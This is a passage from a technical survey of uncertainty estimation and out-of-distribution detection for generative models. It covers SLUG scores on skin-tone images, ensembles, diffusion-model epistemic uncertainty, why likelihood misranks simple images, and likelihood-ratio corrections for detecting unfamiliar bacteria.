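The trace is the sum of the variances of all the output values. It is large when changes to the weights that hardly affect the output for the training images would greatly change the output for x.

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 output values, and computing their variances one by one would take as many runs of the algorithm. The stochastic trace estimate avoids this. Let A be the matrix inside the trace, and let ε be a vector of independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian. Then

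εᵀAε = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ εᵢ εⱼ.

The terms with i ≠ j average to zero, and εᵢ² averages to 1, so the mean of this expression is the trace of A, which López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues estimated by averaging 500 draws. The standard deviation of the error is at most √(2/500) of the trace, or about 6%, however many pixels the image has.

The Gaussian describes only the weights near one trained solution. A network trained from another starting point may reach a different solution, and SLUG does not account for disagreement between the two.

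In *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, Glazunov and Zarras (2022) used three other methods to obtain a distribution over the weights of a VAE's decoder. Bayes by Backpropagation learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weights by simulating a moving particle. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through late in training. With any of these methods, one can sample several decoders and compare the likelihoods they give to an image.

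### What the score flags

To test SLUG, López-Pérez and colleagues again trained VAEs on light, mixed and dark sets of 1,668 images, with ten runs and 512 test images per group. After mixed training, SLUG correlated strongly with reconstruction error. SLUG also tracked the error across skin tones and training sets, but the encoder's standard deviation did not. They then applied the VAEs to PASSION, a separate collection of 4,901 images from sub-Saharan Africa with skin types 3 to 6. Both the error and SLUG were higher for darker skin.

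For a real photograph, however, one can measure the reconstruction error directly by comparing the output with the original. A proxy would be more useful for newly generated images, which have no original, but these experiments scored only real photographs.

The cause of a high score also cannot be determined from the score alone. Even when the networks were trained only on dark skin, both SLUG and the error were higher for dark skin. López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues suggest that the dark-skin images may be more varied, perhaps because collectors relaxed their criteria for patients who were harder to recruit. Training on the mixed set also gave lower errors than training on the all-dark set for every skin tone, including the darkest. This conflicts with the earlier study, in which all-dark training gave the lowest error on dark skin. The earlier networks trained for 15 passes through the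 data and the later ones for 1,000, which might explain the conflicting results.

Removing the most uncertain test images consistently lowered the average error, but a hospital that filtered its images this way could make the under-representation of dark skin worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show dark skin, and the filter removes 40% of these and 10% of the others. The share showing dark skin would fall from 20% to 14% (120 of the remaining 840).

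The same method can estimate the variance of each pixel by estimating the diagonal of the matrix instead of its trace. López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues mapped this variance for four images from ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images taken mostly from people with lighter skin. The maps highlighted ink, rulers and a patch. These objects correlate with the diagnosis, so a diagnostic program may learn to rely on a ruler instead of the lesion. The VAE reconstructed the objects well, so a map of reconstruction error missed them. The lesion was also uncertain in two of the images, though less so than the objects.

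Four chosen examples cannot give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The maps are also expensive to compute for high-resolution or three-dimensional images.

### Ensembles and dropout

The most direct way to see how much an output depends on the weights is to train several networks, called an ensemble, from different starting points and compare their outputs. Dropout is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only one trained network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, produces an output, and repeats this with new selections.

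*Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models* (Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) applies both methods, and two related ones, to a GAN that translates brain MRI scans into another type of scan. Each network or random selection i outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for every pixel. The average of the σᵢ² estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the μᵢ estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If three networks predict a brightness of 40, 50 and 60, each with a variance of 25, the aleatoric part is 25 and the epistemic part is about 67. In most cases the epistemic part rose when the input was a CT scan or a photograph of a face, while the aleatoric part usually did not. These inputs look very different from an MRI scan, so this was an easy test.

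An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training as one. Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, consider this much computation prohibitive for large generative models, and describe dropout as lightweight and effective. López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues call ensembles the gold standard and say that dropout performs poorly in practice. Dropout also requires extra computation when the model is used. A diffusion model that takes 1,000 steps per image would need 10,000 evaluations of the network to produce ten versions of an image.

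### Error bars for a whole distribution

Comparing how close generative models are to reality involves measuring the distance between the learned and target distributions, since scores for individual images do not show which model is closer. Morales and colleagues argue that this distance needs an error bar because it depends on the random start of training and on which real and generated samples are used to calculate it. A theoretical upper limit on the distance cannot replace the error bar, because it describes the worst case and not the spread.

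They compare distributions by precision and recall. Precision is how much of what the model generates is realistic, and recall is how much of reality the model covers. Formally, a pair of precision α and recall β is attainable if there is a distribution s such that

p(x) ≥ β s(x) and q(x) ≥ α s(x) for every x.

The distribution s accounts for a fraction β of the real data and a fraction α of the generated data. Suppose 80% of patients have light skin and 20% dark skin, and a model generates perfect images of light skin only. If s is the distribution of light-skin images, the precision α is 1 and the recall β is 0.8.

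If the model generates perfect images of both groups but in the proportions 95% and 5%, precision and recall form a curve. When s equals q, precision is 1 and recall is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. When s equals p, recall is 1 and precision is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The curve passes through the point where both are 0.85, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

Morales and colleagues estimated such curves for the diffusion models in their ring experiment. They recorded each model's precision at 500 levels of recall and used the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile as the error bar. The curves for the one-block networks varied widely, but a few were very good, so someone who trained only one network might have got a good curve by chance and judged the design reliable.

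Morales and colleagues suggest that the smallest networks varied because they often get stuck in poor solutions, and the largest because they overfit, but they tested neither explanation. The deeper networks also trained for longer, although extra training brought no noticeable improvement. With four blocks, cutting the training set from 10,000 points to 2,500 both lowered the curves and widened the error bars.

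This is a toy problem with points in a plane, and the best depth for it is no guide to the best depth for medical images. Even here, comparing four depths took 120 training runs, and that many would hardly be feasible for a chest X-ray generator like RadiT XL.

### Separating doubt from sampling noise

A diffusion model adds random noise at almost every step of generation, so two images from the same network differ even if there is no doubt about its weights. The variance between samples therefore mixes the model's doubt with its intended variety. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, separate the two. One step of generation has the form

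xₜ₋₁ = aₜ xₜ − bₜ ε_θ(xₜ, t) + ηₜ,

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in xₜ, aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers, and ηₜ is fresh noise with variance β̃ₜ. For a given xₜ, the covariance of the next state is approximately

β̃ₜ I + bₜ² Jₜ Σ_θ Jₜᵀ.

Here Σ_θ is the covariance of the weights from a Laplace approximation, and Jₜ is the sensitivity of the network's estimate to the weights. The first term is sampling noise and the second is epistemic uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues drop the first term and accumulate the second from step to step:

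Σₜ₋₁ = aₜ² Σₜ + bₜ² Jₜ Σ_θ Jₜᵀ,

starting from zero at pure noise. The final value estimates how much this particular sample would have changed if the weights had been slightly different and all the random draws the same. The formula neglects the correlation between the uncertainty already present and the uncertainty added at each step, which they found to be insignificant in a numerical check. It also leaves out the change in the network's estimate when xₜ itself changes.

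The full Σ_θ is too large to compute. A common shortcut uses only the last layer's weights, but this discards any uncertainty from earlier layers. FLARE, a method from Gupta and colleagues, instead picks m weights at random from the whole network. They prove that under certain conditions the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

They tested it on three kinds of artificial time series by discarding the most uncertain samples and training a classifier to distinguish the rest from the training data. For example, if the classifier's accuracy fell from 70% before filtering to 55% afterwards, filtering removed three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The table shows this reduction for FLARE, the last-layer shortcut and BayesDiff, an earlier method that includes sampling noise in its uncertainty.

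| Time series | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sine waves of two kinds | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Waves of changing frequency | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

For damped waves, the text of the paper gives 76% instead of 85%, but FLARE ranks first either way. FLARE also did best on a grid of nine clusters, where it gave high uncertainty to generated points between the clusters, while BayesDiff gave them low uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested the method on images. The filter discarded half of the sine waves and three quarters of the waves of changing frequency. In medicine, discarding so much could remove examples of rare diseases along with the faulty samples.

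Sampling noise and errors in the network can also combine to make the samples worse. Wan and colleagues treat the network's error as extra random noise that spreads the generated molecules too widely, and they adjust the sampling to compensate. In one experiment they added noise to real molecules and had the network remove it, and the molecules came out worse when it had more steps to reverse. But a fixed network makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, so some of the damage may be bias rather than random noise.

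### Models that share a blind spot

Retraining reveals variance but not bias, and an ensemble misses even part of the variance. Suppose n models each estimate some quantity, such as the share of patients with a rash. Let b be the bias of a single estimate, V its variance over possible training sets and random starts, and C the covariance between two models' estimates. The mean squared error of the ensemble's average is

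b² + C + (V − C)/n,

while the expected variance among the n estimates is V − C. Disagreement therefore leaves out C, the variance that the models share, as well as b. Models trained on the same photographs share the accidents of that collection, which can make C large.

*A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2024) extends this formula from single numbers to whole distributions, using a function that measures the similarity of two samples. One example is an ensemble that saves compute by using the same model at successive stages of training. Its members had a variance of about 0.0052 and a covariance of about 0.0049. Disagreement between them would therefore capture only about 0.0003, or 6% of the variance, and none of the bias.

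They also report evidence that when a generative model stops producing an under-represented group, the loss appears only in the bias, so disagreement within an ensemble would not reveal it.

SLUG uses one network instead of several, but its low scores can mislead in a similar way. If an atlas contained thousands of overexposed photographs of dark skin, the model would learn the wrong colours, yet those photographs would constrain the weights and tend to lower the score for similar ones. The matrix G depends on the number of training images and their effect on the network, not on how they compare with the patients a clinic will see.

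High uncertainty is better evidence of scarce data, but it is imperfect. In the ring experiment, the width of the error bars also depended on the number of blocks, even when the amount of data was the same. SLUG stayed high for dark-skin images even when the training set contained only dark-skin images. A high score is a reason to collect more images of that kind and see whether the score falls.

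Finding a shared blind spot requires real images of the group in question and a direct measurement of the error on them. In the first skin-tone experiment, 500 test photographs of dark skin were enough to reveal a gap that the encoder's variance had not shown. Such a test is possible only if someone knows which group to look for, and a hidden subgroup, such as patients with a particular rash, may have no label.

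## Why likelihood fails to flag unfamiliar images

A detector that flagged any unfamiliar input could help find hidden subgroups, and likelihood seems a natural basis for one. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density to a program's training inputs and distrusting the program wherever that density is low, because it was trained on few examples there.

### House numbers and photographs

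Nalisnick and colleagues tested this idea on two normalizing flows (Glow and RealNVP), an autoregressive model called PixelCNN, and a VAE. They trained each model on one collection of images, then compared the likelihoods it gave to test images from that collection and to images from another. All the models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Models trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST). A Glow trained on celebrity faces also gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers, as did one trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs.

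Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on house numbers. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,289 nats (the equivalent unit for natural logarithms).

The failure occurred in one direction only, since a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as expected. The simpler images had the higher likelihood whichever dataset the model was trained on, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing, so this is not the kind of epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble can reduce. The gap was also present throughout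 training, so stopping earlier would not remove it.

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution), Kim and Yoon (2026) measured an AUROC for this pair of 0.081 with Glow and 0.026 with another flow, ResFlow. Because these values are far below 0.5, flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would work well here, but it would fail for a ResFlow trained on house numbers. That model detects CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.997, which the reversed rule would turn into 0.003. To choose between the rules, a hospital would have to know beforehand whether its anomalies will be simpler or more complex than its normal scans.

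### Entropy and the average likelihood

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, trace the problem to entropy. The entropy of a distribution with density p is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples:

H(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

A uniform distribution over a region of volume V has density 1/V everywhere, so its entropy is log V. Entropy therefore measures how widely a distribution spreads, and small differences in spread add up across many dimensions. Halving the spread along each of 3,072 dimensions lowers the entropy by 3,072 × log 2, or 2,129 nats, which is close to the gap in Glow's likelihoods.

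Let p be the density of the familiar images, u that of the unfamiliar ones and q that of the model. The mean log-likelihood of the unfamiliar images is

E_u[log q(x)] = ∫ u(x) log u(x) dx − ∫ u(x) log [u(x)/q(x)] dx = −H(u) − KL(u‖q).

The same steps give −H(p) − KL(p‖q) for the familiar images. Subtracting one from the other leaves

E_p[log q(x)] − E_u[log q(x)] = KL(u‖q) − KL(p‖q) + H(u) − H(p).

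Flagging images with low likelihoods works only if this difference is positive. KL(u‖q) increases the difference, and it is large when the model fits the unfamiliar images poorly. KL(p‖q) measures how poorly the model fits the kind of data it was trained on. The two entropies do not depend on the model, and they can make the difference negative if the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones.

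If the model is perfect, q = p and the difference becomes KL(u‖p) + H(u) − H(p). Likelihood still fails on average when the unfamiliar images have lower entropy than the training images by more than KL(u‖p).

The published figures for Glow allow a partial breakdown. A Glow trained on house numbers averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on them. No model can average less than the entropy, so the entropy of the house numbers is at most 2.057. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 on the house numbers, so KL(u‖q) was at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or 707 nats per image. The house numbers were therefore a poor match for the model, but some combination of their lower entropy and the model's misfit to the photographs outweighed this. These figures cannot separate the two effects. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

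Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation based on variance. Pixel values in SVHN (the house numbers) and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but those in SVHN vary less. Summed over the image, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. An approximation predicts that a flow that stretches space equally for every image will give higher likelihoods to the data with less variance, whatever the network's weights. The researchers also found that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections. For the same reason, a washed-out scan could appear more normal than a good one.

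### A dense region that produces no samples

Suppose a model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, so each pixel value is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is a constant minus ½‖x‖². For a typical sample, ‖x‖² is about 3,072, because it is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each. At the all-zero point, ‖x‖² is 0, so the log density is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample.

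But the model would almost never generate anything near that point. A sample's usual distance from zero is √3,072, or about 55.4, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. The chance of drawing one at less than half the usual distance is below e⁻⁹⁷⁷. The density is higher near the centre, but that region has very little volume, because halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷².

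If the unfamiliar images instead come from the same Gaussian with half the standard deviation, KL(u‖p) is 977 nats, but their entropy is 2,129 nats lower than that of the familiar images. A perfect model therefore gives them a log-likelihood 1,152 nats higher on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend this result to individual images. If the difference in log-likelihood between a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one has mean μ and variance σ², the unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. Here σ² is 1,632, so this happens in at least 99.8% of pairs, and the perfect model's AUROC is at most 0.002.

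The typical set of a distribution consists of the points whose log density is close to its average value, −H(p). In high dimensions, it contains nearly all samples but, for a Gaussian, excludes the densest point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up to the 2018 study, proposes flagging any input outside the typical set, whether its likelihood is too high or too low.

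This test would catch both the all-zero point and the images with half the spread. It succeeded in many cases where plain likelihood had failed, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. Kim and Yoon also found this variation. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the anomalies, one version of the test had an AUROC of 0.887 with ResFlow and 0.493 with Glow.

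An image can also have a typical likelihood without being typical in any other way. Samples from the Gaussian above look like television static, but a blank image in which every value is 1 has ‖x‖² = 3,072, so it passes the test perfectly. The general reason, according to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, is that the test accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not of the incoming data. The incoming data's entropy and KL divergence may both be very different and still add up to the same likelihood.

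### The choice of encoding

Rotating the 3,072-dimensional space can turn the blank image into a patch of static while leaving the standard normal distribution unchanged. We therefore cannot use the density to tell which of the two images is the anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) generalize this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an image is anomalous should not depend on how a computer encodes it, as long as the encoding loses no information.

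Densities violate this principle. By the same rule that gives a normalizing flow its likelihood, re-encoding x with an invertible function f changes the density to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at a brightness of 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so dark pixels appear anomalous. If the computer stores x² instead, the density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and no brightness appears anomalous. If it stores x³, the density is 2/(3x), which is about 0.7 for the bright pixel and 6.7 for the dark one. The bright pixel then appears anomalous, although the pixels are the same in all three cases.

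Le Lan and Dinh prove similar results in any number of dimensions, under mild conditions. Some encoding makes the distribution uniform, so neither low density nor atypicality can single out any point. Changing just one coordinate can also give every point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, an encoding can swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous point without changing the overall distribution, so even knowing that the data follow a standard normal distribution is not enough to identify anomalies by their density.

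The paper illustrates the problem with an image of 15,625 random pixels. Most are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities fit 1/1001.) The near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. Only the dark grey has a low density, 0.0001, although a viewer would call the white pixels the anomalies.

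These encodings are constructed to cause failure, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with inputs in this way. But cameras, image processing and downsampling all change the encoding, and nobody chose those changes with anomaly detection in mind. The proofs also apply only to continuous data. Relabelling discrete values leaves their probabilities unchanged, although grouping them into different categories can change the probabilities.

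The argument therefore rules out a guarantee that likelihood will detect anomalies, but the density of ordinary pixels may still work. Reliable detection requires an assumption about what the anomalies look like. Dividing the likelihood by a second density, for example, adds such an assumption and cancels the effect of the encoding.

### Blaming the model instead

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, put the failure down to network architecture. Each layer of a flow such as RealNVP splits the pixels into two sets, often like the black and white squares of a chessboard. It leaves one set, a, unchanged and transforms the other, b:

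y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)).

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged pixels. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the scales, so training pushes the scales up. But a large scale also magnifies y_b, which lowers the Gaussian density at the end of the flow unless x_b + t(x_a) is close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when −t(x_a) predicts the other half of the pixels well.

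Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a network trained on images of clothing could also predict the pixels of handwritten digits. When Kirichenko and colleagues split the image into top and bottom halves, which makes neighbours far less useful, the first layer instead encoded information about one half in the other. The next layer used that information for the prediction, and this also worked on digits.

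"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" shows that flows can give one collection of images a high likelihood and another a low one if explicitly trained to separate them, but ordinary training does not produce this separation. Restricting the network that predicts the pixels improved detection, as did training flows on features that describe an image's content.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, found models that succeed on the best-known pair. They trained a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix on CIFAR-10, along with masked autoregressive flows, which use a different kind of network from Glow's. All of them detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 1.0. But a better fit sometimes came with worse detection. When trained on clothing, a small autoregressive flow detected digits with an AUROC of 0.918, while a larger one with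 a much higher likelihood on clothing reached only 0.735.

Just and Ghosal also reject the variance explanation, because it treats each pixel separately. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and less variance, but the two do not overlap. In their tests, a neural network with only three hidden units separated the house numbers from the photographs, classifying more than 95% of each correctly.

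The entropy identity helps to reconcile these results. For a given encoding, H(u) − H(p) is the same for every model, so only the KL terms can explain why a plain Gaussian succeeds where Glow fails. The house numbers' low entropy raises their average likelihood, and the architecture determines whether KL(u‖q) is large enough to offset this. The problem persists in newer architectures. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a speech generator, where mispronounced sounds can have high likelihoods, and also attributes it to models favouring low-level structure over meaning.

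Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the failure to estimation error. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarize their argument, the photographs and the house numbers do not overlap, so a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers zero density and KL(u‖q) would be infinite. On this view, the failure must come from a poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise would make the two collections overlap.

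Noise alone is a weak answer to this objection. Suppose the nearest photograph differs from a house number by 0.1 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. That difference would lower the log-likelihood by 3,072 × 0.1²/(2 × 0.01²), or 153,600 nats, far more than any entropy gap discussed here.

Overlap matters much more if the familiar distribution contains a few of the unfamiliar images. If they make up a fraction ε of it, p(x) is at least ε·u(x) everywhere, so KL(u‖p) is at most log(1/ε). This limit is only 21 nats if they make up one image in a billion. A perfect model would therefore reject simple images that never occur, but it could give its highest likelihoods to simple images that are very rare. If one in a thousand supposedly normal hospital scans were abnormal, the limit would be 7 nats. A perfect model of those scans would fail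 on average if the entropy of the abnormal scans were more than 7 nats below that of the whole set.

### Restoring the order with noise

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or celebrity faces, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels. At some weaker noise level, the likelihoods of the house numbers must largely overlap with those of the photographs, so a typicality test would probably miss them too.

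A real detector has no labels showing which images are unfamiliar, so it cannot add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), instead adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training images. It uses a separate network, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, to convert each image into a list of features, and finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the new image's features and those of any training image. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the new image and computes the flow's likelihood for the result. The standard deviation is 0.04 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.16 for a similarity of 0.6.

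Another experiment gave the flow only the noise and no image. The table compares the AUROCs with ResFlow. In each heading, the first dataset is the training set and the second supplies the anomalies.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | House numbers, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood of the image | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Likelihood of the noise alone | 0.994 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
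| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

SPEM restores the expected order, but this does not show which explanation is right. Noise raises an image's entropy and makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so Kirichenko and colleagues would expect the same result. Noise also changes KL(u‖q), which Kim and Yoon's theory does not control. In a further test, Kim and Yoon used pure noise as the anomaly and varied its strength. The flow trained on celebrity faces behaved much more like the one trained on house numbers than the one trained on CIFAR-10, even though they consider the faces to have about as much entropy as CIFAR-10. They conclude that entropy differences alone cannot explain this.

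The noise-only version shows that the likelihood itself contributes little to detection. The flow never receives the image, so its likelihood can reflect only the strength of the noise, which depends on λ. In effect, the flow converts a similarity score into a likelihood. Using λ directly did as well as SPEM or better on nine of the ten dataset pairs the researchers tested, and they do not claim that SPEM improves on it. The separation between familiar and unfamiliar images comes from the ImageNet features, which could miss a small lesion that hardly changes an image's similarity to normal scans.

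Kim and Yoon argue that likelihood can still help when the similarity score is weak. They replaced λ with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.78 to 0.82, so the likelihood did help. But all three tests used house numbers as the training set, and likelihood already works in that direction. Without added noise, the same type of flow had scored at least 0.995 on each test.

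## Detecting unfamiliar bacteria and unfamiliar patients

The best test between two known distributions is the ratio of their likelihoods. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists. If the distribution u of the anomalies were known, the best anomaly score would therefore be p(x)/u(x), with a low value signaling an anomaly. Using the likelihood p(x) alone amounts to assuming that u is constant, so that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. A laboratory or hospital does not know u, but it may be able to make a better guess than a constant.

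### Bacteria discovered after training

A laboratory can look for a bloodstream infection by sequencing the DNA in a patient's blood and using a classifier to identify the bacteria. An ordinary classifier must pick one of the classes it was trained on, so it may confidently label a DNA fragment from an unknown bacterium as a known one. This would happen often, because researchers are still discovering new bacteria. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet known.

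The researchers built a test by splitting bacterial genera by date of discovery. The familiar classes were ten genera known before 2011, including Escherichia, Salmonella and Staphylococcus. The researchers used sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 to tune the method, and sixty discovered later as the unfamiliar classes in the final test. They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 bases, a common length in sequencing, and took 100,000 fragments per genus. The familiar fragments in the final test came from newly sequenced genomes that the model had not seen.

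An autoregressive model trained on the ten familiar genera predicted each base (A, C, G or T) from the bases before it. Its likelihood separated familiar from unfamiliar fragments with an AUROC of only 0.626. Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood depended heavily on GC content, the percentage of bases that are G or C. GC content ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria.

Suppose that 60% of the bases in the familiar genera are G or C, with frequencies of 0.3 each for G and C and 0.2 each for A and T. A model based only on these frequencies gives each G or C a log-likelihood 0.405 nats higher than each A or T. An unfamiliar 250-base fragment with 70% GC has 25 more of these bases than a typical familiar one, so its log-likelihood is 10.1 nats higher. If gene patterns in the familiar fragment add 8 nats under the full model, the unfamiliar fragment still has the higher likelihood.

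To cancel this effect, Ren and colleagues train a second model, called the background model, on the same fragments after replacing some of the bases at random. Replacing 10% of them leaves a ten-base pattern untouched only 35% of the time, but hardly changes the base frequencies. The score is the log of a likelihood ratio,

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x),

where θ is the original model and θ₀ the background model. Suppose that a fragment consists of a background part x_B and a part x_S containing the characteristic patterns, and that the two are independent. Then

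LLR(x) = [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ₀(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)].

The first bracket is zero if both models describe the background equally well, which leaves only the patterns. In the example, the random replacements would lower the frequencies of G and C to about 0.295 and raise those of A and T to 0.205. The background model would therefore cancel about 9 of the 10 nats, enough for the familiar fragment to score well above the unfamiliar one. In effect, the background model replaces u, so the method assumes that unfamiliar bacteria resemble scrambled versions of familiar ones.

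The amount of scrambling matters. With only 1% of bases replaced and no penalty on large network weights, the background model also learned the patterns, and the AUROC on the tuning genera was 0.551. The best setting replaced 10% of bases and included the penalty. Ren and colleagues found the same setting when they tuned on artificially mutated familiar fragments, so the method doesn't need real examples of unfamiliar bacteria.

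The table gives their AUROCs for the final DNA test and for two pairs of image collections from the previous section. In the image columns, the first collection is the training set and the second supplies the anomalies.

| Score | Bacterial DNA | Clothing, digits | CIFAR-10, house numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.755 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Confidence of one classifier | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.910 |
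| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 | 0.857 | 0.946 |
| Ensemble of 5 generative models | 0.628 | 0.221 | 0.146 |

The likelihood ratio was the best method on DNA, but it performed far worse there than on images. At a true positive rate of 80%, its false positive rate was 47.4%, compared with 66.1% for the plain likelihood. One reason is that the new genera are scattered among the familiar ones on the bacterial family tree, whereas the digits in the image test look nothing like the clothing.

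Genera that were genetically further from the training set were easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.570 between distance and AUROC. For Lelliottia, a close relative of Escherichia, the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of about 0.54 and the ensemble of classifiers about 0.87. For Dietzia, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.80 and the ensemble 0.31. Since the two methods miss different genera, a laboratory might do better by combining them, although it would have to deal with false alarms from both.

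### Other corrections

The ensemble of generative models in the table uses a score from *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018). This score is

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)],

where the mean and variance are taken over the models. The score assumes that the models disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. The variance can have a large effect. If the log-likelihoods of a house number differ between models with a standard deviation of 50 nats, the score subtracts 2,500, more than the 2,289 nats by which Glow had favoured house numbers over photographs. With five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.075 to 1.00. Choi, Jang and Alemi were surprised by this, because for a simple Gaussian the score is highest at the centre, where almost no samples lie. Ren and colleagues got only 0.146 on the same image pair with a different model, PixelCNN++, so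 the success may depend on the architecture.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an ordinary file compressor as the second model. Simple images compress to small files and also get high likelihoods. The score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the compressed file and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score signals an anomaly. This is again a likelihood ratio, because a code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). The assumption is that the generative model predicts familiar images better than a general-purpose compressor does, and unfamiliar ones worse. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. The correction helped less when the anomalies were similar photographs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of the same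 kind with different classes, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the complexity correction to diffusion models and reports results comparable to the best generative detectors.

A typicality test can also average the log-likelihoods of a batch of inputs and check whether the result is close to the average for the training data. If single log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 40 nats, a shift of 20 nats is hard to see in one scan. The average of 25 scans has a standard deviation of 8 nats, so the same shift is much easier to see. Serrà and colleagues point out that this assumes every input in the batch comes from the same source. A batch test could therefore detect a new scanner, but one unusual patient among 25 would move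 the average by only a twenty-fifth of that patient's own deviation.

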